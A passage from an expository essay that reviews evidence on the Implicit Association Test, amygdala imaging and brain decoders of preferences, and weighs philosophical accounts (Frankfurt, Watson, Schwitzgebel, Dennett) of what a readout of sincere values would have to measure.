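| 5 | 20 | Black faces | White faces | Not scored |
| 6 | 20 | Black faces, good words | White faces, bad words | 890 |
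| 7 | 40 | Black faces, good words | White faces, bad words | 800 |

Half of the people, chosen at random, do the two pairings in the opposite order, because practice with one pairing can slow people down on the other.

The usual score, D, divides the difference in speed by the spread of the person's own response times, so that slow or erratic people do not get large scores just for that reason. In this example she is 90 milliseconds slower in block 6 than in block 3. If the standard deviation of all her times in those two blocks is 300 milliseconds, the first half of the score is 90 ÷ 300 = 0.30. She is 100 milliseconds slower in block 7 than in block 4, and if the standard deviation there is 250, the second half is 100 ÷ 250 = 0.40. D is the average of the two:

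D = (0.30 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.35

D can range from −2 to 2. The full scoring procedure also sets rules for errors and for very fast or slow responses. Nosek, Bar-Anan and colleagues (2014) tested a shorter version of the IAT in *Understanding and Using the Brief Implicit Association Test* and found that D scoring did better than the alternatives.

A D of zero means that she was equally fast with both pairings. To conclude that she has no preference, researchers have to assume that equal speeds reflect equally strong associations. But *The role of recoding in implicit social cognition* describes a model in which the score also depends on how careful people are to avoid errors and on whether they simplify the task by recoding it. For example, someone might sort the items in one pairing by whether they seem familiar, without thinking about race.

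### How precise one person's score is

Greenwald and Lai pooled 58 estimates of the IAT's test–retest reliability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions, and got 0.50. If scores follow bell curves, this means that the person who scores higher of two on the first occasion will score higher on the second about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Greenwald and Lai consider this good enough for studying correlations in groups but problematic for describing individuals.

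Project Implicit, a website where anyone can take the test, used to describe a D of 0.15 as a weak bias, 0.35 as a moderate one and 0.65 as a strong one. Cummins and Hussey estimated the uncertainty of these scores by repeatedly resampling a person's trials. The 95 per cent interval for a score of 0.35 ran from 0.02 to 0.68, so the woman in the example might have almost no bias or a strong one. For a score of zero, it ran from −0.38 to 0.38. The IAT was still the most precise of the six implicit measures they compared. Project Implicit has since changed its feedback.

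Such intervals are based on a single sitting and don't include changes from one day to the next. Psychologists can estimate the uncertainty from both sources with the standard error of measurement,

SEm = SD × √(1 − r)

where SD is the standard deviation of scores across people and r is the test–retest reliability. If SD is 0.4, the SEm is 0.4 × √0.5 ≈ 0.28. The 95 per cent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 times this, which for a D of 0.35 is −0.20 to 0.90.

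*The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT* defends the Implicit Association Test (IAT) against the criticism that people's scores correlate weakly from one occasion to the next. It argues that this criticism relies on a false analogy with measures of height or intelligence, because attitudes change with context. If so, the weak correlation may reflect real changes in attitude, but a score that changes with context is then weak evidence of a person's lasting values.

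People can also fake the test, though few do it well without advice. Greenwald and Lai report that most people can easily change their score once someone tells them to respond slowly to one of the two pairings.

### Predicting behaviour

If the IAT measures a hidden attitude that matters, its scores should predict what people do. In *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), Greenwald and colleagues combined 122 research reports on topics from consumer choices to race. The average correlation between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or physical responses was 0.27, compared with 0.36 for self-reported attitudes. They concluded that the IAT predicted behaviour better than self-report in studies of interactions between Black and White people.

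Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, reanalysed the research on race and ethnicity. They kept every correlation separate instead of averaging them within each study, as the earlier analysis had, and corrected what they regarded as errors, including the use of a result based on fabricated data. The average correlation was 0.14 for the IAT and 0.12 for self-report. Some theories expect implicit attitudes to show up mostly in subtle behaviour such as posture and facial expression, but the IAT's correlation with such behaviour was only 0.07, not reliably different from zero. Supporters of the test attributed most of the gap between the two analyses to Oswald's inclusion of correlations that nobody had a theoretical reason to expect.

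With a correlation of 0.27, of two people chosen at random, the one with the higher score will show more of the behaviour about 59 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.14, the figure is about 54 per cent.

*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik, Greenwald and colleagues, 2018) is the largest analysis of behaviour towards social groups, covering 217 reports and 36,071 people. After allowing for measurement error, the IAT had an effect of 0.14 when self-report was taken into account, and self-report had an effect of 0.11 when the IAT was taken into account. The results varied so much that the correlation in a new study could be expected to fall anywhere from −0.14 to 0.32. The 13 results from studies with the best-matched methods averaged 0.37, and the six from studies with the worst-matched methods averaged 0.02. Most studies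 were much too small, since researchers need about 400 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14.

Newer evidence favours self-report. Phipps, Hagger and Hamilton (2025), in *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior*, combined 1,108 studies of many kinds of behaviour. Implicit and explicit attitudes each had a small unique effect on behaviour, and the effect of explicit attitudes was larger.

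Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, report an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design and run a study together. The team included two of Oswald's co-authors and one of Kurdi's. They gave 2,114 White Americans several implicit measures, questions about their racial attitudes and laboratory tests of discrimination. Self-reported attitudes explained about 45 per cent of the variation in discrimination, and the implicit measures explained about a further 2.5 per cent. Some evidence suggested that implicit measures predicted discrimination better among people less motivated to control prejudice. The collaborators agreed that the results could be read either optimistically or pessimistically.

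One objection is that even 2.5 per cent may be too high. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a blog post, complains that the collaboration included no critic of the IAT trained in measurement theory. Ulrich Schimmack had already argued in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2021) that the data give no evidence that the IAT measures a separate implicit attitude. On this view, it is a noisier measure of the attitude people report. Defenders answer that even a tiny effect can matter to society if it influences many decisions. This is a good reason to study groups, but it doesn't make one person's score more informative.

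### Changing the score

Scores on implicit measures could correlate with behaviour because both have the same cause, such as where a person grew up. If implicit associations cause behaviour, changing them should change what people do. A 2019 meta-analysis of nearly 500 studies found that experimenters could shift implicit measures, for instance by repeatedly pairing concepts, but that the effects on behaviour were generally trivial. Changes in implicit measures did not account for the changes that occurred in behaviour or self-reported attitudes.

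*Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?* (2021), a philosophy paper, treats one interpretation of this result as an important criticism of research on implicit bias. Machery (2021) also raises doubts about the causal power of implicit attitudes in his pessimistic review, *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research*. But most of the interventions were brief and single-session, so they may have temporarily changed how people did the test without changing a long-standing association. The analysis therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that implicit attitudes cause discrimination.

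### The amygdala studies

Brain imaging seemed to offer independent evidence. In *Performance on Indirect Measures of Race Evaluation Predicts Amygdala Activation* (2000), Phelps, O'Connor and colleagues scanned White Americans with fMRI while showing them the faces of unfamiliar Black and White men. They focused on the amygdala, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that is involved in emotional learning. People whose amygdala responded more strongly to Black than to White faces tended to show more pro-White bias on the IAT, but not on a questionnaire about their racial attitudes. The relationship disappeared in a second experiment that used the faces of famous, well-liked people, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the first result.

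Cunningham and colleagues (2004) tried to separate automatic reactions to faces from controlled ones. fMRI is too slow to separate the two in time, so they varied how long the faces were visible. When White volunteers saw faces for 30 milliseconds, barely long enough to notice them, the amygdala responded more to Black faces than to White ones. At 525 milliseconds this difference was much smaller, and frontal regions associated with control responded more to Black faces. The amygdala difference shrank more in people with more frontal activity, and it was larger in people who showed more bias on an indirect test.

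A person can show racial bias on the IAT without a working amygdala, which complicates the natural interpretation that the amygdala produces a biased reaction and the frontal lobes then restrain it. In a 2003 experiment, a White American woman with damage to both amygdalae took the IAT and a questionnaire about race, as did a group of healthy women. She still showed the bias on the IAT, and her results did not differ from theirs. Her case doesn't show how much the amygdala contributes to the bias in other people.

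The samples in this research were small. Oswald and colleagues found 26 correlations between IAT scores and brain activity in studies of race and ethnicity, with about 17 people each on average. They estimated the overall correlation at 0.42, the highest for any outcome, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.11 to 0.73. For differences in the response to Black and White faces, the measure the amygdala studies used, the estimate was 0.36, with an interval from −0.35 to 1. Self-reported attitudes correlated with brain activity at 0.33, although that figure comes from only two results.

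### Why the correlation does not validate either measure

Random error in two measures weakens the correlation between them. The expected correlation is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

The reliability of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) is about 0.50. If the amygdala measure were equally reliable, measurement error would make a true correlation of 0.40 between the two appear as 0.20. With 17 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.48 to be statistically significant. About one study in nine would reach that threshold through sampling error, and each would report a correlation more than twice the expected 0.20. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published correlations will be too high.

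Oswald and colleagues also refer to Edward Vul and others' 2009 critique of brain-imaging research. Some researchers had searched the brain for voxels whose activity correlated with a score and then reported the correlation for only those voxels. This inflates the correlation for the same reason that testing a decoder on its own training data inflates its accuracy.

Larger samples would solve these problems but would not show what the correlation means. Among children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Amygdala activity and IAT scores could similarly share a cause other than a hidden dislike. The amygdala responds to novelty, uncertainty and anything that seems important, so inferring dislike from its activity is a reverse inference. A White volunteer who has met few Black people may find Black faces less familiar, which could increase her amygdala response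 and slow her down on the IAT. A volunteer who worries about appearing racist might react similarly.

To validate either measure as a test of hidden attitudes, researchers would already need to know the attitudes it was meant to reveal. The best available substitute for that knowledge is behaviour, which the IAT predicts weakly.

### Does a biased score show insincerity?

Suppose a manager says that race should make no difference to how people are treated. Her D score on the race Implicit Association Test is 0.65, which Project Implicit would once have called a strong bias. Over ten years, she has treated equally qualified Black and White people the same in hiring, pay and promotion, even when nobody was checking. Is her professed value insincere?

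Her score is probably above zero, since the interval Cummins and Hussey give for 0.65 runs from 0.36 to 0.94. But Greenwald and Lai report that about 75 per cent of people in large internet samples show a preference for White over Black. Suppose that this is also true of people who profess racial equality, and that 10 in every 100 of them are insincere. Even if all 10 show the preference, they are only 10 of the 75 who do, so showing it raises the chance that someone is insincere from 10 per cent to at most about 13 per cent.

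*A meta-analysis on the correlation between the implicit association test* (2005) lists five possible reasons why people's self-reports differ from their implicit test scores, including limited insight into one's own mind, differences in how the two measures work, and the possibility that they measure unrelated things. Only one of the five, a motive to distort self-reports, involves dishonesty. According to Oswald and colleagues, this meta-analysis found that pressure to give a socially acceptable answer did not affect how closely the two measures agreed, though other analyses have reached different conclusions.

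The inference also assumes that an association is a value. A man whose heart races on a plane may still sincerely believe that flying is safe. Similarly, the manager may associate White faces with good words and think the association has no bearing on how she should treat anyone. If she notices the reaction and corrects for it, the correction is evidence that she cares about fairness, though someone who accepts the first reading could answer that her restraint conceals what she really thinks. Frontal activity like that in Cunningham's experiment would show that she was exercising control, but not whether the reaction or the control was more truly hers, which depends on whether endorsing a value makes it one's own.

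Her conduct is better evidence than her score, though it isn't conclusive. She might treat people fairly only because she fears a lawsuit, or she might favour White colleagues in small ways that her records don't capture. In the second case she may still sincerely value equality but fail to live up to it. An investigator could look at her decisions that carried no legal risk, and at what she does when someone shows her that she has been unfair, since a sincere person would usually want to put it right.

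A low score would not prove that she is sincere either, because someone can associate Black and White faces equally with good words and still not care whether people are treated equally.

With a brain emulation, an operator could remove most of the noise by restarting it from the same saved state and repeating the IAT thousands of times, with the items in a different order each time. Cummins and Hussey point out that even exceptional precision is little evidence of what a test measures. An edited emulation that consistently paired the operator's name with good words might have gained the association without becoming loyal, and one that didn't might still be loyal, just as the manager can be fair despite her score.

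## Decoding preferences and choices

Psychologists can't check an implicit measure against the hidden attitude it is supposed to reveal, but researchers who study everyday preferences can offer a volunteer two snacks and see which one she takes. Several groups have used brain activity to predict such choices. However, a choice is not the same as a value, which limits what these predictions can show.

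### Liking, wanting, choosing and judging good

The word "preference" can mean several things. Liking is the pleasure a person gets from having something, and wanting is the pull she feels towards it beforehand. Choosing is taking it instead of something else. Judging it good is believing that it is worth having or doing.

Wanting something, enjoying it and thinking it good usually go together, but not in a smoker who is trying to quit. She craves a cigarette, hardly enjoys smoking it, and believes she shouldn't have it. If she lights one anyway, an examiner who inferred her values from that choice would be wrong, even if a decoder had predicted the choice correctly.

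Animal experiments suggest that liking and wanting depend on partly different brain systems. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in their striatum. The rats would have starved even with food in front of them. But when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as healthy rats do, which suggests that they still enjoyed it.

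### A common signal for value

Many economic theories assume that people give each option a single number, its subjective value, and choose the option with the highest. This would explain how someone can compare a sandwich with a cinema ticket. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants to find where brain activity varies with subjective value. For each point in the brain, they calculated the share of studies that reported a peak within 10 millimetres and compared it with the share expected by chance.

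Most of these studies reported signals that rose with value. Of those 200 studies, 42 per cent reported a peak near the same point in the left ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, and 23.5 per cent reported one near the same point in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

Brain activity that rises with reward may reflect importance rather than value, in which case it would also rise when a person faces a large loss. Bartra and colleagues therefore compared studies of gains with studies of losses. The anterior insula and parts of the striatum responded more strongly to both larger gains and larger losses, as a signal of importance would. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the ventral striatum, activity mostly rose with value, both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and for money as well as rewards such as drinks and music.

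Later studies broadly agree, with some complications. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, an experiment with 18 people, found that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded to value but not importance, while the ventral striatum responded to both. *Economic value in the Brain*, a meta-analysis of 24 studies of how much people would pay for things, linked this to the ventral striatum but also to areas on the side of the prefrontal cortex.

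The meta-analysis by Bartra and colleagues shows where studies agree, but not how strong the signal is or how well it would predict one person's choice. Half of the studies had 17 participants or fewer. Inferring a preference from brain activity, a form of reverse inference, is also a problem. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, combined 466 experiments and found that the value network overlaps with the default mode network, a set of regions that are more active when people are not busy with a task. The overlap includes the central part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where activity could mean that a person values what she sees or that her mind has wandered.

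If the brain puts everything on one scale, even a perfect reading of this signal would show how much a person values something but not the reason, which is what most people want to know. A man who gives to a charity because he cares about its work and a man who gives because he enjoys being praised could have identical readings.

### Predicting purchases

*Neural Predictors of Purchases* (Knutson, Rick and colleagues, 2007) describes one of the first attempts to predict purchases from brain activity. The researchers analysed data from 26 volunteers, who had $20 to spend in each of two sessions. In the scanner, the volunteers saw a product for four seconds, then its price, set 75 per cent below retail, for another four seconds, and then chose whether to buy it. After each session the researchers picked one trial at random and carried out the volunteer's decision, which gave volunteers a reason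 to answer honestly. The volunteers bought about 30 per cent of the 80 products.

In one study, the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was more active when volunteers saw products they wanted. The medial prefrontal cortex was more active when the price was lower than they were willing to pay, and the right insula was more active before they refused to buy. Using these three signals, the researchers correctly predicted 60 per cent of decisions in a sample with equal numbers of purchases and refusals, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

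Knutson and colleagues also asked the volunteers how much they wanted each product and what they would pay for it. They compared statistical models using pseudo-R², which is zero if the predictors don't help and approaches one as predictions become perfect. It was 0.528 for the volunteers' answers and 0.105 for the brain data. Adding the brain data to the answers raised it to 0.533, a statistically reliable but very small improvement.

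This comparison may favour the volunteers' answers, because they gave them after the scan and people may say they want a product more once they have decided to buy it. But the volunteers' earlier choices also predicted purchases much better than the scan did. Each product appeared twice. Volunteers who bought it the first time bought it again 87 per cent of the time, and those who refused it refused again 95 per cent of the time.

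### Responses to things people are not choosing

It would be more useful to predict choices from brain responses recorded before people know they will have to choose. Predicting a purchase a few seconds in advance is not very useful if the researcher can simply wait. *Neural Responses to Unattended Products Predict Later Consumer Choices* (Tusche, Bode and Haynes, 2010) tested this with cars. One group of volunteers rated how attractive the cars were, while the other did a different visual task with the cars in the background. After the scan, the researchers asked both groups which cars they would be willing to buy.

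Activity patterns in the insula and medial prefrontal cortex predicted the answers about equally well in both groups. In *Neural Random Utility*, Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019) reported more than 75 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. The similar results in the two groups suggest that the brain evaluates things a person is not paying attention to, which would make it harder to hide a preference by ignoring the object.

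Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, point out two weaknesses in the car study. Nobody had to buy a car, and people answering hypothetical questions tend to overstate what they would pay and to favour options that seem virtuous. The study also never tested the decoder on cars missing from its training data, so the decoder could have learned to recognise a particular red hatchback and associate it with "yes" without detecting how much the volunteer valued it.

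Hypothetical choices may be less of a problem for the brain data than for people's answers. Kang, Rangel and colleagues (2011), in *Hypothetical and Real Choice Differentially Activate Common Valuation Areas*, found that activity in some brain areas varied with the value of goods in both real and hypothetical purchases.

In 2011, Ifat Levy and her colleagues scanned volunteers while they looked at 20 goods, then had them make real choices between every possible pair, twice. The researchers predicted that each volunteer would choose whichever item had produced more activity in brain areas already linked to value in that person. According to Webb and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, these predictions were right 56 per cent of the time. For the pairs furthest apart in the ranking by brain activity, they were right 83 per cent of the time, but this figure comes from few choices because each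 person has only one pair made up of the top and bottom items. Smith and colleagues note that the volunteers also occasionally had to decide whether to buy the same goods during the scan, which may have led them to think about buying throughout.

Webb and colleagues blame much of the low accuracy on measurement error. In a simple linear model, if b is the true effect of brain activity on choice and the noise is independent of the activity, the estimated effect will be about

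b × (variance of activity) / (variance of activity + variance of noise)

If the noise has nine times the variance of the activity, the estimate will be a tenth of the true effect, and researchers may wrongly conclude that a region plays no role in choice. The reanalysis also considered how much brain activity differed between two items, not only which item produced more. Even then, the brain data were barely as good as information about price and quality at accounting for the choices. Combining the brain data with the price and quality information worked better than using either alone.

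### Choices between unfamiliar snacks

In a harder test, Smith and colleagues showed 27 hungry volunteers pictures of 100 snacks, three times each, and told them only that they would have to eat some of one snack at the end. After the scan, the volunteers unexpectedly had to choose one snack from each of 50 pairs. The researchers used whole-brain activity to train a model for each person on 48 pairs and tested it on the other two, repeating this until they had predicted every choice. Each snack appeared in only one pair, so the model could not succeed by recognising snacks from its training.

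For just over half of the volunteers, the model predicted choices better than chance and was right 68.2 per cent of the time. Its probabilities for these volunteers also roughly matched how often they made each choice. When the probability for an option rose by 10 percentage points, they chose it about 8 points more often. For the other volunteers, accuracy was below 60 per cent and not significantly better than chance.

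The method's true accuracy may differ between people, but by less than the two groups' scores suggest. Webb and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 61 per cent. If that were everyone's true accuracy, luck alone would give about six people in ten a score of 60 per cent or more on 50 choices, and these people would average about 65 per cent. The actual split was somewhat sharper, so some of the difference between the groups may be real.

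Smith and colleagues got better results when they averaged the volunteers' brain activity to predict how much the group would value new snacks. Averaging reduces noise that differs from person to person. They did not compare the brain data with what volunteers could have told them, so the experiment doesn't show whether scanning people predicts how much they value the snacks better than asking them does.

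The best evidence that brain data can predict behavior better than asking people also comes from group forecasts. In 2012 Emily Falk and her colleagues scanned smokers watching advertisements from three campaigns to help people quit. Ranking the campaigns by activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex gave the same order as ranking them by the increase in calls to a telephone helpline, while ranking them by the smokers' own opinions did not. With only three campaigns, a random ranking would be right one time in six, but other researchers have since reported similar forecasts for online fundraising. These results are useful to advertisers but don't help an examiner who wants to know about one particular person.

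### Values people refuse to sell

Most people would give up a favourite snack for a few dollars but would not betray a friend for any sum they are likely to be offered. If the brain represents such commitments with the same value signal it uses for snacks, a decoder trained on snack choices might also read them. Gregory Berns and his colleagues tested this in 2012 by scanning 32 adults as they considered statements such as "You are a tea drinker" and "You are pro-life", each paired with its opposite. The volunteers chose the statement in each pair that applied to them. After the scan, they could earn up to $100 by signing a document that stated the opposite of what they had chosen. The researchers counted a value as sacred to any volunteer who refused to put a price on it.

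Statements about sacred values produced more activity than other statements in the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, but not in the brain's reward areas. Berns and colleagues concluded that people treat sacred values as rules about right and wrong instead of weighing their costs and benefits. If so, the signal that predicts snack choices may carry no information about the values that matter most to people.

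The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. The study found no difference in the reward areas, but with 32 volunteers it could have missed a small one. The two areas that did respond also take part in many other tasks, including thinking about other people's beliefs and, in many studies, lying. The test of sacredness was unusually good because refusing to sign cost the volunteers real money, but it wasn't perfect. Someone might refuse out of embarrassment, or sign because they think the document is meaningless and plan to give the money to their cause.

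Research on public goods offers little help. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* tested four kinds of goods, including environmental goods, which people may value for moral reasons. Activity in the value areas followed people's rankings of all four kinds together. The relationship held when the researchers left out any one kind, including environmental goods, so it doesn't show that the signal follows the value of environmental goods in particular.

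### Political ideology

In a 2014 study, Woo-Young Ahn and his colleagues scanned 83 volunteers as they looked at nonpolitical pictures, some pleasant, some neutral, some threatening and some disgusting. The volunteers then filled in a questionnaire about their political views. A decoder could use brain responses to the disgusting pictures, especially those of mutilated bodies, to predict with very high accuracy whether a person was liberal or conservative. The response to a single picture was enough. The volunteers' own ratings of the pictures did not predict their politics in this way.

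The decoder found a pattern that went with answers to a questionnaire, which isn't the same as reading anyone's political values. The researchers could have learned the same thing from the questionnaire. The decoder's output was a position on a scale from liberal to conservative, which doesn't show what a person thinks about any particular issue or how much she would sacrifice for it. If a conservative changes her mind about politics but finds mutilated bodies as disgusting as before, the decoder may still classify her as conservative.

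The high accuracy also needs independent confirmation. In 2024 a Dutch team repeated another well-known study, which had linked political views to the size of brain regions in 90 people. With 928 people, the team also found that conservatives had slightly larger amygdalas, but the relationship was much weaker than in the original study. They did not find the original link between liberal views and the size of the anterior cingulate cortex.

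### How many people a study needs

Scott Marek and his colleagues explained in 2022 why reported correlations between brain features and personal traits so often fail to replicate. They analysed brain scans of about 50,000 people from three large projects and measured how strongly features of the brain correlated with traits such as cognitive ability and mental health. The typical correlation was about 0.01, and the largest they could replicate was 0.16. A typical brain-imaging study had about 25 participants, a sample so small that a correlation can easily be off by 0.4 in either direction. Two such studies could find strong correlations in opposite directions when the true one is close to zero. Researchers need about 780 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1.

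Marek's warning applies to comparisons between people. Smith's snack decoder learns from many choices by the same person, so having few volunteers doesn't undermine it in the same way. Ahn's decoder does compare people, and so would any decoder meant to tell from a stranger's scan whether she was honest or loyal. Stable values like these are traits, and researchers usually have to compare people who have a trait with people who don't to learn what it looks like in the brain.

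Tamas Spisak, Ulrike Bingel and Tor Wager thought Marek's conclusion too pessimistic. They replied in 2023 that decoders combining signals from the whole brain can give replicable results for some traits with a few hundred people or fewer, as long as researchers test them on people outside the training data. In 2025 Leon Ooi, Thomas Yeo and their colleagues examined 76 traits in nine datasets and found that longer scans can partly make up for a smaller sample. On average, scans of about 30 minutes were the most cost-effective. These approaches make predictions more reliable, but none of the three groups claims that brain scans can identify a particular person's moral commitments.

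### Snacks and commitments

Snack preferences are an easy target for decoding because researchers can check the answer within minutes, volunteers make dozens of choices between items of the same kind in one session, and the decoder is tested on new choices much like those it learned from. Even so, 50 choices give only a rough estimate of how well a decoder works on one person. If it gets 61 per cent right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

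A civil servant might say she would resign rather than falsify evidence. She will probably never be ordered to falsify any, so researchers may never observe a choice they could check the decoder against. If she does receive that order, they will have only one choice to check.

Researchers could ask her what she would do, but people answering hypothetical questions lean towards what seems virtuous. They could offer her small bribes in a laboratory, but someone who turns down $20 may behave differently when her career is at stake, and someone who takes it may think the experiment doesn't matter. They could train the decoder on people who have faced such an order, but there would be few of them, and they would probably be scanned afterwards, when the experience might have changed how their brains respond to the subject. The decoder would also have to work on someone it wasn't trained on, and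 brain data have been least reliable for predictions about new people.

A decoder that works well for snacks would still produce a result for the civil servant. The result might be correct, but the researchers would not know the decoder's error rate for this kind of use.

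## What a readout of sincere values would have to measure

Researchers can't check a decoder's reading of the civil servant, because she may never be ordered to falsify evidence. They would also have to decide what counts as a right answer. When she says she would resign rather than obey such an order, she might be lying, she might be wrong about herself, or she might mean it today and feel differently in a year. Philosophers disagree about which of these would show that she doesn't really value honest evidence, and what a scan would have to find depends on who is right.

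### Five parts of a sincere value

A person sincerely values something if she both professes the value and holds it. This involves at least five things, and a person can have some of them without the others.

| Part | The civil servant | Someone without it |
|---|---|---|
| Avowal | She says that she values honest evidence | An official who cares about honesty but never mentions it |
| Belief about herself | She believes what she says | An honest official who thinks of herself as a cynic |
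| Motivation | The thought of falsifying evidence moves her to refuse | An official who praises honesty but feels no pull towards it |
| Endorsement | She thinks it good that honesty moves her | An official who is honest from a dread of punishment that she considers childish |
| Stability | Honesty still moves her when she is tired, afraid or alone | An official who is honest only while her boss is in the room |

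A perfect lie test would show only whether a person's stated values match what she believes she values. A decoder trained on people's choices measures motivation, but only for choices like those in its training data. No existing method has been shown to measure whether an individual endorses a value or how stable that value is.

### Higher-order desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having a certain kind of desire about their own desires. His essay, reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will* (1982), is about freedom, but it also suggests a way to tell a person's values from her other desires.

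A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. In Frankfurt's example, a doctor who treats addicts wants to desire the drug so that he can know what craving feels like, but he doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt is mainly interested in what he calls second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move him to act.

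Frankfurt contrasts two addicts who have the same physical addiction. Both want the drug, also want to refrain, and always end up taking it. One hates his addiction and wants the desire to refrain to win. Siding with that desire makes it more truly his own, and he can say that the craving moves him against his will. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire wins. If values are the desires a person sides with, the unwilling addict values abstinence even though he never abstains.

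A perfect decoder of cravings would give the same reading for both men. To tell them apart, a scan would have to detect the second-order volition, and researchers would need examples of people who have one to train a decoder for it. If they found those people by asking, some of the labels would be wrong and nobody would know which, because Frankfurt holds that a person can want something without feeling or knowing it, even while believing that he doesn't want it, and that the same is true of desires about desires. The decoder would also have to tell the difference between wanting to refrain and wanting that desire to determine what one does. Thought decoders that recover only the gist of a sentence could not do that.

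### Valuing as judging good

Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is just another desire. Someone who can be indifferent to which of his cravings wins can be equally indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins, and adding a third order raises the same problem. Frankfurt answered that the series ends when a person identifies decisively with one desire. Watson replied that this either ends the series arbitrarily or shows that identification matters rather than the order of the desire.

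Watson, following Plato, argues instead that to value something is to judge it good, and that such judgements motivate people independently of their appetites and emotions. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath without valuing the child's death at all. Upbringing can also produce desires that resemble values. Someone raised to believe that divorce is wicked may still feel averse to it when she no longer sees any reason to stay married. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends she would set out, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life.

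On this account, a value differs from other desires in why the person has it, not in what it is a desire for. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to stay healthy or because she enjoys eating. A scan for values would therefore have to show why a person has a desire, which the value signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex doesn't do.

The scan would also have to take place when the person is calm, or predict what she would say if she were. Watson points out that a strong desire can distort someone's judgement, so that she calls its object good only while she wants it. Self-deception is harder to rule out, because a self-deceived person believes what she says. An examiner could ask about her values on many occasions when she is calm, using a lie test each time, but he would still be relying on her account of herself.

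If a person never felt inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, Watson would take that as evidence that she didn't hold it. He also concedes that it is something of a fiction to say most people have a coherent conception of the good life. Many people may therefore have no worked-out set of values for a scan to find.

### Valuing as a way of living

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, argues that to have an attitude is, at root, "to live a certain way". In his example, valuing one's marriage means putting time into working through its tensions without resentment, being willing to compromise one's career for it, not thinking seriously about an affair, and being alarmed if one's spouse seems to change. Saying one values the marriage is a minor part of this pattern.

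The pattern consists of dispositions, which are tendencies that show in suitable circumstances, as a glass's fragility shows when someone drops it. Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. A person values her marriage if her dispositions are close enough to those ordinary people would consider typical of valuing a marriage.

Schwitzgebel tests the idea on an imaginary brain scanner of the 22nd century. It finds in a woman named Andi whatever brain state some theory equates with believing that giraffes are born six feet tall. But if anyone asks Andi, she says that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her the true figure was six. Schwitzgebel concludes that she doesn't have the belief, whatever the scanner found. He also imagines aliens who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, make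 plans to get more of it and feel pleased when they succeed. He argues that they value molybdenum over gold, no matter what is inside them.

If he is right, a scan can only provide evidence about dispositions, and when the scan and the dispositions conflict, the dispositions determine what the person values. A useful scan would have to predict how a person would act, feel and think in a wide range of circumstances. The best current decoders predict only one narrow kind of choice.

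Critics complain that Schwitzgebel neglects the science of why these dispositions occur together. Doctors classify many illnesses by their cause, even when the symptoms vary, and neuroscientists might one day have reason to classify attitudes similarly. Schwitzgebel replied in 2012 that no brain-imaging study had yet produced categories that served better than everyday ones for what people care about when they attribute attitudes, which leaves open the possibility that one will.

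### Interpreting the whole pattern

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed a related view called interpretationism. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* summarises it as the view that to believe something is to be prone to patterns of behaviour that people can usefully classify by attributing that belief. An observer who takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance assumes that a person is rational and has beliefs and goals, and the assumption is justified because it leads to good predictions. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, Dennett sometimes takes this stance even towards a thermostat.

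An interpreter can't attribute attitudes one at a time. If the civil servant resigns, it may be because she values honest evidence, has quarrelled with her minister, or has found a better job. The right explanation depends on what else she believes and wants, and the interpreter has to work all of this out together from everything she says and does. On this view, a reading from one brain region could not be a reading of her values. A complete record of her brain might help to predict her behaviour, but someone would still have to interpret that behaviour. Davidson and Dennett also accept that two interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, with no further fact for a scan to discover.

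Interpretationism seems to leave out private thoughts and feelings, such as the contempt of an official who has followed every rule for 30 years while despising them, and who would never show it. Schwitzgebel thinks Davidson and Dennett gave too much weight to outward behaviour. His own account gives the official's contempt equal weight, so a scan that detected it would be more useful on his account than on theirs.

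### The argument from dispositions

All four accounts make a person's values depend partly on circumstances that may not be present. Frankfurt includes in a person's will the desires that would move her if she acted, Watson's cool moment may never arrive, and the other two are explicitly about what a person is prone to do. This supports an argument against reading values from a scan:

- A decoder infers a person's occurrent state, meaning what is going on in her mind during the recording.
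- Valuing something is at least partly a matter of dispositions, meaning how she would think, feel and act in various circumstances.
- Two people can be in the same occurrent state and have different dispositions.
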